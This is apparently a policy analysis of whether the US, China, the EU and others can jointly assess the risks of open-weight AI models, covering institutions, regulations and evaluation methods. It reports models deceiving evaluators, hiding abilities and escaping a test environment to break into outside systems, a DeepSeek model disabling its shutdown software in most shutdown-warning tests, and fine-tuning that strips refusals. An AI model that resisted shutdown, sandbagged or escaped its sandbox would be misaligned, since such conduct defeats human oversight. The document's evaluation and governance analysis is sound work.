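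A government that only translates prompts and comments on drafts has little reason to accept an unwelcome finding, which matters for any attempt to bring in China or the UAE. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the exercise. Open-weight models make direct access easier because each institute can download the same weights, but it still needs the computers and staff to run them.

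American involvement has declined. The United States helped lead the pilot, advised on the second test and is not listed among the participants in the third, although that exercise used a version of the harder hacking test that CAISI had built. The United States was still a listed member in July 2026. No fourth exercise had been published when Adan and colleagues wrote in November.

The network has put more effort into guidance since then. In February 2026 it listed eight points of consensus, including that evaluators should state their purpose, report uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them (UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). The members met again in Seoul in July, having just completed their first guidance document. It contains advice for outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable and bringing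 out a model's full ability, but no request that any government rely on another's results.

The conflict between openness and security also remains unresolved. In a companion piece to the guidance, the Canadian institute argued for maximum transparency but would withhold test material on weapons and cyberattacks, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Withholding that material is prudent, but rivals would need it to check each other's serious findings.

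The American and British institutes had already come closer to influencing a release on their own. In late 2024 they ran separate but complementary tests of OpenAI's closed model o1 before its launch and gave the company their findings while it could still act on them, according to NIST, the American standards agency. An assessment of an open-weight model would also have to happen before release, but the o1 tests involved two close allies and a company that had agreed to take part.

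### The United Nations

The UN has far wider membership but no testing programme. Its General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reviews evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it. In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

The panel has 40 members from all regions of the world. Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. Its first report, presented in July, estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It also says that the length of software tasks agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

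Tanner and colleagues report that participants in the July meeting saw the panel's report and the *International AI Safety Report* converging on the same risks. Their agreement is weaker corroboration than it would be if the reports had separate leadership, since Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. Still, governments outside the original Bletchley group have now received much the same account of the dangers through an institution to which they belong.

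The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and was open to all 193 member states. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, whereas most other groups ranked safety first. A majority of governments might therefore prefer to spend the meeting on topics other than dangerous models, even without the rivalry between the United States and China.

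The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, when its current mandate ends. The panel's mandate runs for three years. Participants in the July meeting doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

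Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's APEC summit. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement a year later at a conference in Shanghai, where WAICO has its provisional headquarters. As of August 2026, WAICO had not published an assessment of any model, and Chinese officials said its establishment was accelerating.

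WAICO's signatories included no Western country and few African ones. It is unconfirmed whether the UAE signed. Some participants in the July meeting called the project more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments, which may be too harsh for an organisation that is still being founded. Chinese officials present WAICO as a way for countries to innovate together and narrow the gap in AI ability, rather than to assess risk. A critical finding about a Chinese open-weight model would conflict with that purpose, because free models are a large part of what China has to offer the other members.

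A smaller Chinese proposal is closer to joint assessment. In Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research body, invited organisations around the world to pool their tests and their capacity to run them. This pool would be a natural counterpart to the institutes' network. Nobody has reported a joint test under the proposal yet, and if each side builds its own pool, the two may produce scores that aren't comparable.

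### Summit declarations

The United States, China and the UAE all signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, along with 25 other countries and the EU. The declaration recognised particular risks from frontier AI, including misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control, and it led to Bengio's report. China signed the closing statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The United States and China both endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in February 2026.

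It would be a mistake to read much into these changes. Britain refused to sign in Paris but runs one of the most active testing institutes in the world. The declarations bind nobody, and a government can sign a broad one without accepting anything about a particular model. (The promises that companies made at the Seoul summit of 2024 are more specific, and a later section takes them up.)

### Unofficial dialogues

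Experts can discuss subjects that officials avoid. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held private talks on AI and national security since 2019. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that these talks helped prepare the official Geneva meeting of May 2024. The talks also led to a 2026 Brookings report on the risks of AI in the hands of non-state actors such as terrorists, where the US and Chinese governments have fairly similar interests.

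The Tsinghua centre has also made proposals in public. On 24 September, the day before the White House announced the incident channel, its researcher Sun Chenghao suggested that the governments name the responsible departments, decide which incidents require notification and bring officials together with technical experts (China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026)). The timing does not show that he influenced the result, since the Americans had brought their own proposal for an alert system to New York days earlier. His list contains much of what the official texts left out. It appeared in a state-run newspaper, so Chinese officials probably did not strongly object to it.

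The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio, Yao and Zhang. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, and that none should substantially help design weapons of mass destruction. Governments have not adopted these red lines in any agreement. Several of the scientists went on to lead or advise the *International AI Safety Report*, where their influence is easier to see.

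In the Singapore Consensus of May 2025, which has a narrower subject, researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions agreed on priorities for safety research, covering how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them once they are in use. Rivals can share this research fairly safely, because a better test for loss of control helps everyone. The Consensus has not led to a joint test by the American and Chinese governments.

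### Participation compared

The last column uses the four degrees of agreement introduced at the beginning: common terms, common test methods, accepted results and agreed consequences.

| Body | US | China | UAE | Open-weight developers | Degree of agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *International AI Safety Report* 2026 | Declined to back it | Panel nominee | Panel nominee | Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and G42 reviewed drafts; no Chinese developer did | Common terms |
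| Institutes' network | Member, but absent from the third test | Not a member | Not a member | Models from Meta, Mistral and Google tested | Common test methods, in part |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Voted against the panel's members; sent an adviser to the dialogue | UN member state | UN member state | Companies could attend the dialogue | Common terms |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Outside | Founder | Unconfirmed | No formal role reported | None on risk so far |
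| Summit declarations | Signed Bletchley and New Delhi, not Paris | Signed all three | Signed Bletchley | Not signatories | Common terms |
| Unofficial dialogues | Private experts | Private experts | No leading role | Some company researchers | Common terms among experts, not governments |

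## Do American, Chinese and European rules assess the same risks?

Governments are more likely to accept each other's findings if their rules already call for assessing the same dangers in similar ways. Many of the same dangers appear in the American, Chinese and European systems, but neither China nor the US federal government requires developers to assess severe risks before publishing a model's weights. The European Union requires this only for the largest models.

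### The dangers on each list

Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said in September 2026 that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The official documents partly support his claim.

China's fullest list of AI risks is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, a national standards committee, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It was released on 14 September, following versions in 2024 and 2025, as 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) records. The committee warns that a model pursuing a goal may acquire system privileges without permission, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. It describes models that escaped a test environment and broke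 into real outside systems to raise their scores, probably referring to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The preface says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself and that people may not be able to foresee or control where this leads.

The Chinese list is also much broader than the others. OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026) finds that it contains all the catastrophic risks discussed in the United States, and adds cognitive warfare, damage to cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions. TC260 counts export controls by "certain countries" as a safety risk, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. Washington would find it hard to endorse the whole list, because it uses such export controls itself.

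The American federal list is much shorter. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up tests only for advanced cyber abilities. CAISI, the government testing body, has separate agreements with developers that also cover biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The order's tests do not cover loss of control, and the law firm does not list it among the risks covered by the agreements. However, The Indian Express reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has named uncontrollable agents as a subject for talks with China.

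The EU's main document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, is a voluntary guide to its AI Act. It singles out four severe risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU is closer to China than to the US government on loss of control, but it doesn't include the political and cultural risks that China's list does.

### China regulates services more than models

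Framework 3.0 is guidance, not law. In an interview reprinted as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng (文禹衡), a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a yardstick regulators can use when supervising a company. A Chinese developer therefore has more reason to follow it than ordinary advice. According to the interviewer, the framework also prohibits some ways of downloading and using open-source models, but these prohibitions concern the user's conduct.

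In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun (李阳春) of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside organisations verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei (王志伟), an official at a technical centre of the internet regulator, acknowledged that China still lacked regular specialist tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards.

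In October, Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, provided a rare public example of outside testing. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that the group ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. After a warning that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public interface and had no special access. Its report could still inform users, but it came out about ten days after the model, too late to affect the decision to release.

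China's binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Some of these companies must complete a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. Duties after launch include controlling content and protecting users. Regulators can also inspect the training data and algorithms behind a service, which gives them some insight into how the developer built the model.

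A developer that publishes weights and offers no public service in mainland China probably has no duty to file. Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI but do not offer it to the mainland public. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, said more cautiously in The Indian Express that releasing weights "may not clearly count" as providing a service. A regulator could argue that a download page on a Chinese site is a public service, and no public ruling appears to settle the matter. The exemption is clearer for weights that a company posts only on Hugging Face, which China blocks.

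DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI and Alibaba all run their own services, so they go through the filing system anyway. But a filing covers the service, which a user abroad who downloads the weights doesn't use. If another Chinese company builds a public chatbot on those weights, that company has to comply with the filing rules.

Without a rule on weights, few Chinese developers have published safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety tests for about 31 of them (3.6%), according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026). Developers may have run tests they did not publish, and many of the 857 are probably small models that need little testing. Still, a foreign government that wanted to rely on Chinese results would find few published.

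### The United States offers tests but does not require them

PBS reported that Trump declined to sign an earlier version of the June order, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The version he signed requires several agencies to design a classified test of AI models' cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".

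A developer that chooses to take part can ask whether a model in development meets that description. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other, jointly chosen trusted partners. Officials can use this time to strengthen the defences of hospitals, banks and power companies before attackers have the same abilities.

The order does not mention open-weight models, but it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of a model. "Publication" would naturally include posting weights. An American open-weight developer could still use the 30 days, then give selected partners early access, much as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. But the order would not stop the developer from publishing the model if the NSA found it dangerous.

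Some observers doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls it "voluntary in form", and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, treats it as mandatory in practice. The government has ways to press a company. The legal writer 张颖 (2026) recounts in *欧盟的“有条件需要”* that in June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's frontier models, and Fable 5 briefly went offline worldwide. Such pressure works on a closed model at any time, but it stops working on an open-weight model once someone has downloaded the weights.

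CAISI has a different role from the NSA. When the Commerce Department gave CAISI its present name in June 2025, it asked the centre to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks and to assess both American and rival systems. CAISI can therefore test a model with its developer before release, or download an open-weight model afterwards, as it has done with DeepSeek's. The June order gives CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role. Davis Wright Tremaine nevertheless expects the new process to build on CAISI's work, because CAISI has much of the government's technical expertise.

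Foreign evaluators could repeat an unclassified test, at least in part. But if the NSA reported that a Chinese open-weight model had crossed its classified threshold, neither China nor the EU could check the claim.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 adds promises about company management. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary and not enforceable in court. All the companies except Anthropic have published model weights, but no Chinese developer signed. An auditor could check whether a company followed its own release policy, which would be useful if that policy were strict.

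In July 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would go further. It would apply the approach of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act nationwide and permanently override state rules. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report on their models and any serious incidents. The bill would also create an emergency power to shut models down. According to Mowshowitz, who had not read the whole bill when he described it, an under secretary of commerce would enforce it without CAISI's involvement.

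Mowshowitz notes that the bill does not require developers to bring catastrophic risk below any particular level, and that its full licensing scheme applies only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. Opponents fear that a regulator could later lower those thresholds and require licenses from open-weight developers. Mowshowitz replies that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risk. He is right that the two aims conflict, but a law could exempt weak models and small developers, so the dispute is about who sets the thresholds and how easily they can change them. There is no sign that Congress has passed the bill.

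### European duties can begin with a download

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model, paid or free, on the European market, as UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* explains. A developer abroad that offers its weights for free download in Europe can therefore have duties under the Act even if it runs no service there.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Protection against theft achieves little once the weights are public. The developer does most of the testing, but the Commission's AI Office can demand documents or evaluate the model itself.

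Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's ordinary documentation duties. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption requires a genuinely free licence and disappears entirely for a model with systemic risk. 张颖 says that frontier Chinese models with at least 70 billion parameters bear the full duties whether they are open or not, but the Act's presumption depends on training effort and not on size. A common estimate of that effort is six operations for each active parameter and each token, or piece of text, in the training data. For a model that uses all 70 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, this gives

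6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24,

which is below the line.

The Code of Practice explains how a developer can meet these duties. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing makes it easier to show compliance but doesn't guarantee it, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*. Companies that don't sign must prove compliance in other ways. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI described how its practices match the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

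The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included no Chinese or Emirati developers, and none is known to have joined since. Reports that Chinese developers did not sign in August 2026 concern a different document, the code on labelling AI-generated content. About 190 organisations signed that code, and Lenovo was the only Chinese-owned company named among them, according to 张颖. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the labelling code does not affect the duties for general-purpose models.

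The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that only gives weights away, and has no office or revenue in Europe, has much less to lose than one with customers there.

### A red line and a critical level

The two countries' risk frameworks also use similar-sounding thresholds that work differently. In 2025, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It has no legal force, but it resembles American companies' frameworks more than TC260's framework does.

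*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the laboratory's framework to models available at the time. For each risk, the researchers consider where the model will run, who or what might cause the harm, and which ability would make it possible. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks an intolerable risk. The study covered seven areas, including cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication, and none of the models tested crossed a red line. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the work in February for five areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks, which are central to CAISI's agreements.

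Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets Critical Capability Levels, which a review of the April 2026 version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes additional measures. If a model reaches the level for cyberattacks, Google DeepMind can add safeguards and still release it. A model that crosses the Shanghai red line for cyber offence is in the intolerable zone by definition. The American threshold is therefore closer to the Chinese yellow line than to the red one, so two evaluators could both report that a model was "below the threshold" and mean different things.

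Filters and account checks may make this difference manageable for a closed model. Open models are released without most of these safeguards, so their reaching Google DeepMind's critical level should count almost as much as crossing a red line.

### One model under three systems

The table broadly compares the three systems. The American column covers only federal policy, but state laws such as SB 53 do bind the largest developers.

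| | China | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe risks named | Cyberattacks, loss of control and other catastrophic risks, with many social and political harms | Cyberattacks in the June order; also biological and chemical weapons in CAISI's agreements | Cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Who tests | The company, outside bodies and regulators | The NSA's process and CAISI, if the developer agrees | The developer; the AI Office can also evaluate |
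| When | During development, under the guidance; before some public services launch, under the law | Before release, for up to 30 days under the June order | Before release and while the model is on the market |
| Is it binding? | For public services, but not for models as such | No | Yes, though the Code is voluntary |
| Model published only as weights | Probably no duty to file | No duty | Full duties if it has systemic risk; few if it doesn't and the licence is free |

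Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou trains a model on 30 trillion tokens, and the model uses 60 billion parameters for each token. The company's tests show that the model can break into moderately well-defended computer networks after a little fine-tuning. The start-up has no app and doesn't sell access to the model, but it plans to post the weights on Hugging Face under a free licence.

In China, TC260's guidance would encourage the start-up to assess the danger, and a regulator could ask what it had done. But the start-up would probably not have to file anything before posting the weights. If another firm later used them in a public chatbot in Shanghai, that firm might have to undergo a security assessment, but by then hackers elsewhere could have had the model for months.

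The American government would ask nothing of the start-up either. The June order invites developers to cooperate, and PBS described the expected participants as companies based in the United States. CAISI could download the model once it was public and warn American users about it. If the start-up were in California instead, it could offer the NSA early access, but it could also decline, or publish the model even after a bad result.

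The European rules depend on training compute. Training this model took about 6 × (6 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or 1.08 × 10^25 operations, which is above the 10^25 threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The start-up therefore has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks, even though it charges nothing for it. With 20 trillion training tokens instead of 30, the figure would be 7.2 × 10^24, and the start-up would owe only the copyright policy and the data summary unless the Commission designated the model anyway. That model might be nearly as good at breaking into networks, because the danger does not fall in proportion to the amount of training.

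The EU therefore has the only binding rule that would apply before this release, but that rule can miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train. The NSA's test directly measures the relevant ability, but the developer can ignore it. A binding rule that used a test of ability to determine which models it covers would be stronger than either.

### From shared risks to shared tests

Companies have come closer to a common method than governments have. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* groups its risk tiers under the same four risks as the European Code: cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek's release policy of 3 December 2026 has nearly the same four, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), and the company calls them systemic risks, the AI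 Act's term.

The Code and DeepSeek also take similar approaches to testing. The Code asks developers to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to bring out a model's abilities in ways that guard against the model deliberately underperforming (Apollo Research, 2026). DeepSeek also requires a safety margin before it publishes the weights of its most capable models, and it plans to test them with the protections of its online service switched off. Actualno reports that DeepSeek has credited both "the emerging international discussion" and expert judgement for its red lines. DeepSeek has not said that it copied the Code, but it seems likely that someone there had read it.

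Identical wording can still lead to different decisions. Suppose two companies set a red line at a 50% success rate on the same set of cyberattacks, and a model scores 42%. A company that requires a five-point margin can publish the weights, but one that requires ten points cannot. DeepSeek documents its margin internally, so outsiders may never learn how large it is.

DeepSeek's scale also depends on what competitors release. Its strictest level covers models that match or exceed the best closed systems in a dangerous area, according to Inc. Russia. If an American laboratory released a much stronger closed model, DeepSeek's model could drop to a lower level without any change in what it can do, which would not happen under an absolute threshold. A relative scale is defensible if the aim is to measure marginal risk, though a closed model with strong safeguards does not make the same ability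 freely available to attackers.

American, Chinese and European rules therefore share terms for cyberattacks, but have less in common on loss of control, for which the US government has announced no test. They do not yet share test methods, because they differ on which models to test, how much margin to leave and whether outsiders can see the results.

China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which Tse said would be the first of its kind in the world, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. The standard may soon offer a more concrete basis for comparison. If it includes test procedures and pass marks, American and European evaluators could apply them to any open-weight model without asking Beijing or the developer for access.

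## Can all sides accept one risk assessment of an open-weight model?

Governments that distrust each other can still test the same open-weight model, so they have a fair chance of agreeing on its score in a particular test. They are much less likely to agree on whether that score means the model is too dangerous to publish. To reach that judgment, testers have to choose which threat to consider, which tasks to use, how much effort to put in and what to compare the results with, and two careful teams can choose differently.

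### The threat and the file

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assessed gpt-oss before its release in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They covered biology and cyber security but left out self-improvement because they judged that the model was not close to a dangerous level there.

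A government that worries mainly about small-time criminals would assume a much poorer attacker, and might clear a model that fails under OpenAI's assumption of a better-funded one. Both findings would be valid, but nobody could compare them. An agreement would have to describe the attacker before testing began.

Testers also have to choose which version of a model to run, because developers often publish it in more than one precision. The lower-precision version has rounded weights, so it needs less memory. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used the lower-precision version because Z.AI seemed to use it for its own customers. The American testers then reproduced two of Z.AI's published scores to check that neither the rounding nor a mistake in their set-up had weakened the model.

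CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, without help from Z.AI. A laboratory in Beijing or Abu Dhabi could test the same file now or in five years. The developer of a closed model can change or withdraw it, so outside laboratories can't count on being able to test the same version later.

However, this advantage covers only the open-weight model in most comparisons. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed American models, and its ability tests used versions of the leading ones that the public cannot get, with their surrounding filters switched off. A Chinese institute could check GLM-5.2's score of 21.4% on a test of writing cyberattacks, but not the 57.2% that CAISI reported for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. OpenAI's gpt-oss would be a weaker but fairer point of comparison, because both sides can download it.

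### Which tasks to use

Testers can't spread a disease to find out whether a model helps to do so, so they use substitutes. In cyber security, one substitute is Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, which gives the model 41 known weaknesses in software that runs inside the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working attack on each. UK AISI built a harder exercise called The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network has no defenders, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-run company.

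Most biology tasks, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, are harmless in themselves. For one of OpenAI's tests, scientists wrote down procedures they had used that nobody could find online. The testers kept 52 of these and asked the models one question about each. A good score shows that a model has practical knowledge a weapon-maker would need, but not that it could guide a beginner through the whole project.

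If an agreement relies on a single test, the choice of test can determine which model looks more dangerous, even within one subject. In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, alongside those for the American model gpt-oss. Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher than gpt-oss on one cyber security test (50.5% to 42.2%) but lower on another (40.0% to 49.5%).

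Secret tasks cause a different problem, but public tasks may end up in a model's training data, or developers may tune their models to them. In CAISI's May 2026 evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81% on a public set of programming problems. On a programming test that CAISI keeps secret, they scored 44% and 78%. The two tests measure somewhat different skills, so leaked tasks can't fully explain the wider gap. But *How far behind are open models*, an analysis from the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

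The same analysis gives a reason to distrust the secret tests. People who run them on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and poor hosting can lower a model's score. CAISI avoided this by running the models itself. But a Chinese developer can't inspect the secret questions, and has little reason to accept an embarrassing result on trust. The testers could publish their questions after the assessment and write new ones for the next model. This would be expensive, and publishing questions about weapons would be unwise.

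### How hard the testers try

Even after all sides agree on the tasks, the results still depend heavily on elicitation, which is how evaluators get the model to perform. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics problems, the model scored 5 to 10% lower without the instructions that Z.AI had supplied.

Computing time can affect a model's test results far more than wording does. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports a test of GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed OpenAI model, on hacking tasks graded by how long they take a human expert. At first the model succeeded half the time on tasks of about 3.1 hours. When the testers gave the same model an allowance of ten million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, the figure rose to 10.5 hours.

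Token allowances vary widely. UK AISI permits 100 million tokens for one attempt at its simulated network. CAISI allows between half a million and one million in several of its agent tests, giving input tokens less weight. The tasks differ, so neither allowance is wrong, but any agreed level of effort would have to include a token allowance.

Even close partners can report slightly different scores for the same model. CAISI's own report gives GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, while a joint report from later in July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives it 24% on the same 41 weaknesses. CAISI put the standard error of its score, a measure of random variation, at 0.9 points. If the second score was about as precise, the gap is roughly twice the standard error of the difference, so chance might only just explain it. Neither report mentions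 the discrepancy.

OpenAI's researchers tried several further ways to improve gpt-oss's hacking, and none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

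### With and without safeguards

Because anyone who holds the weights can remove a model's trained refusals, an assessment of the released version alone can badly understate the danger.

In OpenAI's study, researchers asked gpt-oss long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The researchers also trained an internal version, which OpenAI never published, to comply and to be as strong as possible at biology. It scored higher than human experts, whose level the researchers put at about 20%. A report with only the released model's score would have been accurate but almost useless for judging the risk.

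The extra training made little difference on cyber security tasks. The original model had not refused them, so there were no refusals to remove, and the training raised its score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. Without hints, every version failed on all of OpenAI's simulated networks.

When CAISI measures ability, it switches off the filters around American models but leaves every model's trained refusals in place. It acknowledges that its safeguard results show only how easily people can misuse a model by prompting it. The refusals probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's hacking score. The model turned down most openly malicious requests, but it didn't refuse any of ten tasks that involved building an attack without a stated criminal purpose.

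In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The results therefore show that GLM-5.2 is more willing than the American models to discuss dangerous biology, but they don't show how much it would help someone. OpenAI's approach comes closer to measuring that, but it requires deliberately making a more dangerous model and keeping it secure.

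### Safeguards meant to survive release

Because refusals are fragile, some researchers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that filtering the training data builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models.

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss, from about the same time, are less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. After the researchers trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well in biology. This shows that a developer can filter its data and get no measurable benefit, so an assessor should test the result before giving credit for filtering. It doesn't refute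 the case for strict filtering, because halving a dataset is much milder than removing it.

The researchers saw some good news in this, because if the missing text made so little difference, an attacker may gain little by putting it back. But they did not try putting it back themselves, and they list this among the study's limitations.

A model can also look up information it never learned. Much of the improvement on OpenAI's biology tests came from better use of web search. Hacking skills are even harder to filter out, because finding a weakness takes nearly the same skills whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it. Moonshot's restricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking skill, which is consistent with this.

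UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, says that no current method guarantees safety, though combining several could reduce the risk. Assessors would do better to report how much effort a safeguard withstood than to say that it passed. Suppose a safeguard withstands an attacker who spends $10,000 but not one who spends $1 million. A government that fears lone criminals might accept it, but those criminals could get the altered model if the richer attacker posted it online.

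### What a release adds

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could train the model up to the level the company calls High in biology, chemistry or cyber security, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company's safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach High even after strong additional training. The testers found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most biology tests.

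Wallace and colleagues used three Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, as their measure of what was already available. With its extra training, gpt-oss was generally the strongest. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, it scored about 3 to 5 points above the DeepSeek model with web access. The Chinese models had not received the same extra training, so the real lead was probably smaller.

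An American company thus relied on Chinese releases when it judged its own, and a Chinese company could do the same with American releases. Suppose each new model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge. Every developer can truthfully say that its release adds very little, but after ten releases the best open model scores 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend judging absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds. The problem is worse between rival countries, because each country's releases weaken the objection to the other's.

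The parties would also have to decide whether closed models count as available. OpenAI used a version of its closed model o3 without refusals to estimate roughly what attackers might get by evading that model's protections. If closed models count in full, most open releases add nothing, since the best closed models are nearly always ahead. But a closed model's developer can still act against misuse, so it seems wrong to treat the two as equally available. A sensible agreement would count a closed model only to the extent that testers can get dangerous help from its public version.

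### From a score to a verdict

To reach OpenAI's High level in biology, a model must give beginners meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. No test score corresponds exactly to that, so OpenAI's advisory group has to judge whether a model meets the standard. Someone who distrusts OpenAI can repeat many of the tests on gpt-oss and still reject the group's conclusion.

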